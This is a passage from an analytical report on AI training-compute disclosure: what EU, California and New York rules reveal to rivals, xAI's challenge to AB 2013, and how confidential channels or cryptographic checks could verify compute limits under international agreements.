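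A rival could learn more from the other parts of the GPT-6 Astra summary. OpenAI states that the model is not a modification of an earlier one, so its training started from scratch. OpenAI also names GPT-5.6, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4 among the models that generated synthetic training data. A rival estimating GPT-6 Astra's efficiency would therefore know to raise its compute figure to allow for the compute behind those earlier models. It would not know by how much, because OpenAI does not disclose how much of the data they produced.

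In *What the EU AI Act's Training-Data Summaries Do and Don't Reveal*, Maynard collected published summaries into a dataset and concluded that the exercise revealed more about the state of the regulation than about the models. In a later comparison of 11 entries, Maynard found six in the top text band and five in the middle one. Learning which of those two bands a model was in would give a reader who knew nothing else about it almost exactly one bit of information. But the bands often group very different models together and are least useful for telling the largest models apart.

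In a preliminary analysis, AI Accountability Lab's *GPAI Training Transparency* found 80 summaries but none for another 46 models. The AI Office has been able to enforce the requirement since 2 August 2026, with fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Developers have until August 2027 to publish summaries for models that were on the EU market before August 2025.

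### California's law and xAI's challenge

California's AB 2013, in force since January 2026, requires developers of generative AI to publish a high-level summary of their training data that covers 12 topics, including the number of data points. AGORA's *California AB-1170, SEC. 35 (Generative AI Training Data Documentation 2025)* (2025) reproduces the current text, under which this number "may be in general ranges", with estimates for datasets that keep changing. The law doesn't set the ranges, so each developer chooses its own.

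OpenAI's *Training Data Summary Pursuant to California Civil Code Section 3111* shows how little a developer may choose to disclose. OpenAI gives one figure, "trillions of tokens", which covers text, images, audio and video for all its systems together. Taken literally, the phrase could mean anything from 2 trillion to nearly 1,000 trillion. A rival could not use the figure to calculate the compute of any one model.

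The AI company xAI sued to stop California from enforcing the law against it, partly on the ground that dataset sizes are trade secrets. In *Plaintiff X.AI LLC's Notice of Motion and Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026), xAI argued that competitors who knew the size of its datasets could work out what data they lacked and fill the gaps. It made similar claims about its data sources and cleaning methods.

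The claim about size is the weakest of these. A competitor can't tell from a total which data it is missing, especially if xAI reports the total as a range. An exact token count could in principle help a rival estimate compute and efficiency, but xAI's argument was about copying its data. The sources are more sensitive, because a competitor could use them to collect the same data.

District Judge Jesus Bernal refused to block the law on 4 March 2026. According to PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law* (2026), he accepted that datasets could in principle be trade secrets but found xAI's account too abstract. xAI had not alleged that its datasets were unique, or meaningfully larger or smaller than its competitors'. The calculation in bits gives a similar test, since a range helps a rival only if the figure falls outside the range the rival expected.

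Judge Bernal saw a "distinct possibility" that xAI would win on a different argument, that the law violates the First Amendment by compelling speech, but this was not enough for an injunction. The Knight Institute, which works on free speech, has since argued in its *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) that laws requiring accurate information about commercial products should face only relaxed review.

In *xAI's Trade Secrets Challenge and the Future of AI Transparency*, Hattingh (2026) was also sceptical of the trade secret claim. Specific details, such as a recipe, are easier to protect than general information because competitors can copy them directly. A developer could disclose that it filters its data without revealing how. But Hattingh noted that AB 2013 has no exception for trade secrets, and that disclosure to regulators alone might serve some of the same public interest.

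*Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026) reported that at a hearing on 18 November 2026, xAI asked a federal appeals court to reverse the decision, and that the court had published no ruling by 28 November. Judge Bernal has paused the original case in the meantime, but developers still have to publish their summaries. The appeal concerns only temporary relief, so a ruling for xAI would not settle whether the law is constitutional.

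### Choosing the width and the fields

A regulator that wants to limit what rivals learn can choose the width of a band by solving the error formula for w:

w = √(12 × (e² − s²))

where e is the smallest error it wants the rival to have. To keep a rival with an s of 0.1 from estimating efficiency to better than a factor of 2, the band must be about 1 decade wide. For a factor of 3, it must be 1.6 decades. The regulator should use the error of the best-informed competitor, since a width based on a typical outsider would be too narrow. It should also check what outsiders already know, because a band much wider than their existing uncertainty makes the figure less useful without hiding anything more.

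The band edges should be the same for every developer and every report. A developer that picks its own range may centre it on the true figure, so if it reports "20 to 40 trillion tokens", a rival can reasonably guess 30 trillion. With fixed edges, an open-ended top band becomes less informative as training runs grow, because more models fall into it. Adding an edge later, for instance at 100 trillion tokens, would restore some information about new models, but applying it to old models could reveal more about them too.

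A regulator also has to choose the widths of related fields together. Training compute is proportional to active parameters times tokens, so on a logarithmic scale their errors add. If a developer reports the two in bands of widths w_N and w_T, a rival who multiplies the middles gets the compute with a typical error of

√((w_N² + w_T²) / 12)

This estimate is no more accurate than a band of width w on the compute itself only if w_N² + w_T² is at least w². To match a one-decade compute band, equally wide parameter and token bands must each span about 0.7 decades. In the worked example from the EU form, the widths were about 0.02 decades for parameters, derived from the inference figure, and 0.22 for tokens.

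Putting all three figures in one-decade bands would work much better, though a rival could still narrow the compute estimate somewhat by comparing the bands. Suppose the band edges are at powers of ten, and every combination of parameters and tokens within their bands is equally likely on a logarithmic scale. The rival's compute estimate would then be off by about 1.8x in two thirds of cases and 1.5x in most of the others, compared with 1.9x from the compute band alone.

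For the EU form, this would mean giving national authorities the token count and the inference figure in bands as wide as the one for compute. Energy would need a band too, because compute can also be estimated from it. Alternatively, the AI Office could keep the precise fields and check each request from a national authority for combinations that reveal total compute. An authority might request the energy figure and the compute band separately, for different purposes, so the AI Office would also have to track what it had already shared.

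## Reporting compute through thresholds, confidential channels and cryptographic proofs

Reporting compute as a range hides the exact figure from every reader. A regulator can also ask only whether a model's compute exceeded a threshold, keep the answer confidential, or collect one total for a whole company. Under each design, rivals can still infer some information, and overseers can't check everything.

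### What a yes-or-no answer reveals

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training compute exceeds 10²⁵ FLOP. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, set their thresholds at 10²⁶ FLOP.

Let F be a model's training compute, L the threshold and B the compute the baseline would need to match the model's capability. Algorithmic efficiency is B/F, so

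F > L means that efficiency is below B/L

F ≤ L means that efficiency is at least B/L

| Compute the baseline needs (FLOP) | Efficiency if above 10²⁵ | Efficiency if above 10²⁶ | Efficiency if not above 10²⁶ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁶ | under 10 | under 1 | at least 1 |
| 3 × 10²⁶ | under 30 | under 3 | at least 3 |
| 3 × 10²⁷ | under 300 | under 30 | at least 30 |

Learning that a model exceeds the compute threshold helps a rival only if the rival had seriously considered an efficiency higher than the limit in the table. Few rivals would have thought a competitor might be 300 times as efficient as the baseline, so most would learn little from ruling that out.

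Learning that a very capable model is below the threshold can reveal much more. In the last row, the developer would have to be at least 30 times as efficient as the baseline, or have used a teacher model whose compute did not count toward the threshold. A threshold is therefore riskiest for the developers with the most efficient methods.

The next table gives the average information in a threshold answer, using the grades of outside estimate from the previous section and assuming that the estimates' errors follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale.

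| Outsiders' best estimate of compute | "Likely" estimate | "Speculative" estimate |
|---|---|---|
| At the line | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| 3.2 times the line | 0.73 bits | 0.87 bits |
| 10 times the line | 0.29 bits | 0.57 bits |
| 100 times the line | 0.01 bits | 0.10 bits |

Leading training runs are moving down this table. A cluster of 100,000 H100s at 40% utilization passes 10²⁵ FLOP in about three days and 10²⁶ in a month. The experts who led the drafting of the EU code's safety chapter had assumed that 5 to 15 companies would have to meet its obligations. In a statement reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, they warned that hundreds of models might pass the EU threshold within a few years. They named OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 Opus and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro as examples of covered models. A rival would have learned almost nothing from those names,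 because Epoch AI had already put older models from all three companies above 10²⁵.

### Who finds out that a model is covered

The European Commission's *Article 52* requires a developer to notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the EU threshold or learning that a model will cross it. The notice must show that the model meets the condition. The Commission must publish a current list of models with systemic risk while protecting trade secrets.

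A model's presence on that list would not quite prove that it used more than 10²⁵ FLOP, since the Commission can also designate models on other criteria. A model above that threshold could also be missing from the list if its developer successfully argued that it poses no systemic risk, although the law treats this as exceptional.

DeepSeek-V4-Pro shows how much a threshold could reveal about a model close to it. Its active parameters and token count give 9.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP for pretraining, 3% below the EU's 10²⁵ threshold. A rival that learned the model's total was also below the threshold could infer that reinforcement learning and everything else used at most about 3 × 10²³ FLOP. The pretraining estimate omits attention, which could use up that margin by itself, so the true limit might be lower.

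California has no equivalent list. Under the text reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), a developer must publish a transparency report when it releases a model trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP. It covers details such as the release date, supported languages, intended uses and restrictions, but not compute. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) describes a similar reporting duty in New York.

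A California developer can put the required information in the model card it would publish anyway. If it publishes the same kind of card for all its models, readers can't tell which ones crossed the compute threshold. Developers with efficient methods have a good reason to do this, since it hides which models stayed below the threshold.

Both states place extra duties on "large" developers, but that label reveals little about compute. In California, it requires more than $500 million in annual revenue. New York originally defined large developers by compute, but Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* reports that an amendment replaced this with a revenue test.

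California's counting rule could still reveal a model's approximate training compute. The total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material changes. If a developer says that version 2 of a model is below 10²⁶ FLOP and version 3, a small update, is above it, a rival would know that both totals are close to 10²⁶ FLOP.

A rival can also narrow a model's compute to a tenfold range by learning whether it exceeds the thresholds in two different laws. A model known to be above the EU threshold and below California's used between 10²⁵ and 10²⁶ FLOP, provided the two laws count compute in the same way.

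This privacy weakens California's oversight. SB 53 does not require developers to send the state a compute total, so a developer that wrongly counted 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP as 9 × 10²⁵ could skip the transparency report, and officials would have no figure to dispute. Outside estimates are too rough to settle such a case. The law anticipates this problem by requiring California's Department of Technology to review the definitions by January 2027 and every year after that, with the aim of making them verifiable by someone other than the developer.

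### Telling only the regulator

A regulator that receives exact figures can compare a developer's compute with its chip-days and energy use, track efficiency across the industry, and judge whether a threshold needs to move. A developer that wanted to lie would have to falsify several figures consistently. The European Commission can request information and access to models, and can impose fines, though it prefers to start with technical discussions.

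Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, three weeks after gaining these powers, and that it asked developers of models with systemic risk additional questions.

Margoni and King (2026), in *Authority-Mediated Trade Secrecy in the AI Act*, describe the EU's approach as sharing sensitive information confidentially with narrower audiences. The main protection is the AI Act's confidentiality duty (*Article 78*, reproduced by the Future of Life Institute), which requires authorities to keep the information secret and secure and to delete it once they no longer need it.

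If everyone obeys these rules, a rival learns nothing. But a thief who broke into the AI Office could learn more than from a single company's published total, because the office may hold figures from many developers, all counted in roughly the same way. The thief could use them to compare the companies and build a better baseline. Someone who broke into a developer instead might also get its methods, which are worth more than the figures, but would learn about only that developer.

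The Commission and member states may share confidential information with regulators outside the EU if they have a suitable confidentiality agreement, but every additional copy adds to the risk of a breach. If, for illustration, each holder had a 1% chance of a breach in a given year, the chance of at least one breach among ten independent holders would be nearly 10%.

Staff who leave a regulator can also take compute figures with them. The chairs of the EU code's safety chapter want the AI Office to recruit leading technical experts. Britain's AI Security Institute has done this, hiring from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Such experts are better at spotting false compute figures and interpreting accurate ones, and some will presumably return to industry.

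Compute totals become less sensitive as they age. If the field becomes 4x as efficient each year, a developer's 3x lead equals about ten months of progress, so a total from two years ago is weak evidence of who is ahead today. Prompt deletion therefore protects the most sensitive totals only if the regulator can finish with them quickly. A regulator that wants to publish totals could wait until they are out of date. However, deleting old totals makes it harder to measure how efficiency is changing.

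California avoids some of this risk by leaving the information with the developer, so the state doesn't automatically get a copy that someone could steal. If a company removes trade secrets from a published safety document, it must describe and justify the redaction and keep the full version for five years.

### When the overseer is a rival state

Confidentiality rules work only if the developer can trust the recipient. Under an international agreement, the recipient might be the government of a rival state, which could pass the compute figure to its own companies.

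The two sides could use a neutral inspectorate instead. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, point out that nuclear arms control has used both arrangements. The International Atomic Energy Agency inspects many countries, while the United States and the Soviet Union also checked each other directly. With an inspectorate, fewer officials see a figure, but a state still has to trust the inspectorate's staff and computers. Baker and colleagues therefore look for ways to check compliance without anyone seeing the sensitive information.

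Baker and colleagues divide what companies would declare into two kinds. Declarations of ownership list large clusters of AI chips, while declarations of use contain model weights, training data, code and records of how the company used its chips. Ownership is less sensitive, and they note that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear weapon bases were. A rival could use a list of chips to work out an upper limit on a company's compute, but satellite images and company filings often allow a rough estimate of that limit already.

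### Proving that a run stayed under a limit

Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, consider how countries could show that they had not carried out a training run above an agreed limit. Combined with the methods that Baker and colleagues describe, a check on one declared run might work like this:

1. Both sides agree on the limit, the rules for counting compute and a test program whose code they can inspect.
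2. The developer tells the overseer which chip clusters it owns.
3. The developer loads its training code, data, saved copies of the model and records of chip use into a secure computing cluster that both sides trust.
4. The cluster reruns randomly chosen stretches of the training and compares the results with the saved copies.
5. The cluster calculates the total compute and compares it with the limit.
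6. The overseer receives a digitally signed "pass" or "fail" and nothing else.

The signature shows that the result came from the agreed program. Scher and Thiergart call a check "zero-knowledge" when it leaks no sensitive information. The designs they describe depend on secure hardware as well as cryptography, so anyone who broke the hardware could obtain the data or forge the result.

Rerunning a small sample can catch widespread cheating. If a fraction f of the stretches is false, n random reruns catch at least one with probability

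1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

If 5% of the training segments between saved copies of the model are false, rerunning 60 segments gives a 95% chance of finding at least one false segment. For a run of 10²⁶ FLOP with 10,000 saved copies, those reruns would take about 6 × 10²³ FLOP, or roughly 600 H100s for a month at 40% utilization.

But a developer could put all its hidden training into a single stretch, or do it before the first saved copy, so the cluster would also have to check that training began from random values and that no stretch changed the model by a suspicious amount. Baker and colleagues list testing for code and data designed to fool partial reruns as an unsolved problem.

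### Accounting for the other chips

A proof about one run does not rule out a larger, secret one. To do that, the overseer has to know where the chips are and show that they were busy with something else. Scher and Thiergart call this compute accounting. Its central condition is

(H − V) × p × u < L

where H is the number of chip-hours available, V the number already verified as harmless, p the chip's peak operations per hour, u the highest plausible utilization and L the limit.

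A site running 50,000 H100s for 90 days uses 108 million chip-hours. At 60% utilization in 16-bit numbers, 47 million of those hours would be enough for a run of 10²⁶ FLOP. To rule out such a run, the company must account for at least 61 million hours, or 57% of the total. If it could have trained in 8-bit numbers at the same utilization, it must account for 78%.

The overseer can't safely use the industry's average utilization here. If it assumed 40%, it would accept 70 million unexplained hours of 16-bit computation. A developer that secretly achieved 60% could perform 1.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP in that time.

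Unexplained hours also add up over time and across sites. A site that passes the test each quarter could continue a hidden run from one quarter to the next, and several sites could share one run over a network. Scher and Thiergart warn that even groups of about 5,000 chips could matter for this reason. The overseer would have to apply the condition to all connected sites together, over a period as long as the longest run it considers practical.

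Under one proposal, inspectors would limit the data connections between small groups of chips, for instance groups of 128, so that the chips could still serve text to users but could not efficiently take part in a large training run. Inspectors would then not have to count operations at many sites. They would need physical access but would not have to see any code. But they would learn how many chips the company had set aside for serving its models, and a rival that obtained this number and knew the company's total could subtract to find the most chips it had left for training.

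### Leaks that a pass-or-fail result would allow

A proof keeps an exact total secret only if the overseer can't keep changing the limit being tested. Suppose a rival state knows that a run used between 10²⁵ and 10²⁷ FLOP. It could repeatedly ask whether the compute was above the logarithmic midpoint of the remaining range, halving that range on a logarithmic scale each time. After five answers, it would know the compute to within a factor of 1.16. The agreement therefore has to fix the limit in advance, and the test program should reject repeated questions.

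Other rules can reveal the same number indirectly. Baker and colleagues mention testing models for dangerous capabilities at regular intervals of training compute. If the interval were 10²⁵ FLOP, an observer who counted 37 tests would know that the run had used about 3.7 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Testing after each doubling of compute would reveal less.

A compute cap could reveal roughly how much compute developers used, even if they proved compliance without disclosing the figure. If a treaty capped training at 10²⁶ FLOP, companies competing for the best model would probably train their flagships close to the cap. A rival could then assume that two leading models had used about the same amount of compute and estimate the ratio of their efficiencies from their capability scores alone.

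### Which parts are ready

Nvidia, Huawei, Google and Graphcore have built or announced versions of Confidential Computing, a hardware feature that lets an agreed program process encrypted data without revealing it to the chip's operator. According to Baker and colleagues, the UK AI Security Institute used it to run confidential safety tests in a pilot with Anthropic and OpenMined, a group that develops privacy software. But Baker and colleagues expect current versions to be hackable, which is a serious weakness when the opponent is a state.

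They compare three technical approaches:

| Where the check happens | Main advantage | Work still needed |
|---|---|---|
| Inside the AI chip | Sees the most about how a company uses its chips | Secure chip designs that rival states can inspect, and their adoption by chipmakers |
| On the network between chips | Could work with existing chips | Devices to copy the traffic, and a way to confirm that it matches the declared work |
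| Outside the chip, for example with power meters | Could work with existing chips | Reliable sensors, tamper-proof enclosures and better estimates of achievable utilization |

The second and third approaches also need secure clusters that both sides trust. Scher and Thiergart judged that most of the methods they reviewed were years from use, but thought that one secure processor, which could be added to existing chips to check their activity, might take less than two years to design and test.

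Inspectors could start counting chips and installing cameras immediately if governments let them in. Baker and colleagues also consider whistleblower programmes, staff interviews and intelligence work, which need little new technology. These may expose a hidden training run, but an employee who knows about the run may also know the developer's methods, so investigators would have to ask narrow questions and keep the answers confidential.

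Even a working system would cover only large activities. Baker and colleagues limit their proposals to thousands of high-end chips running for several months. Five thousand H100s at 40% utilization perform about 1.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 90 days, so a rule with a 10²⁴ FLOP limit would need more precise and intrusive checks.

### Reporting by company or by site

A developer can also avoid revealing how much compute a particular model used by reporting one total for all its training and research. Suppose a company reports 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP for the year, and a rival thinks its flagship model took between 2% and 20% of that. The rival can then place the model's compute only between 10²⁶ and 10²⁷ FLOP, about as precisely as if the company had reported a tenfold range for the model itself.

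The protection is weaker for a small company that trains only one large model, because its total compute may be close to what that model used. Frequent reports could also expose a training run if the total jumped during the run. A large company's total may not jump, because its chips would otherwise have been busy with experiments or other models.

Totals for each site are usually more revealing. If a company devotes one data centre to training its next flagship model, that site's total is nearly the figure the company wanted to hide. Site totals reveal less when several projects share a site or one training run is spread over many sites.

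The overseer also can't tell how much compute each model used. A company total of 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP could come from fifty runs that each reach a limit of 10²⁶ FLOP, or from a single run at fifty times that limit. The table shows which rules an overseer could still check if it knew the reported totals were accurate.

| Rule in an agreement | With company totals | With site totals |
|---|---|---|
| Cap on a company's yearly compute | Yes | Yes, by adding up its sites |
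| Cap on each training run | Only if the company's total is below the cap | Only if the combined total of all connected sites is below the cap |
| Safety tests for every model above a threshold | No | No |
| Pause in training one dangerous model | No | Only if the whole site stops |
| Shared access to a particular model | No | No |

Aggregate reports would therefore suit an agreement to slow the growth of computing, but not one about the risks of particular models.

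Several developers could also load their exact compute totals into a trusted cluster of secure hardware, which would combine them with benchmark scores and output only the industry's average gain in efficiency. A regulator could use that average to update thresholds. If only two companies took part, each could work out the other's gain from the average and its own, but with six, each could work out only the average of the other five.
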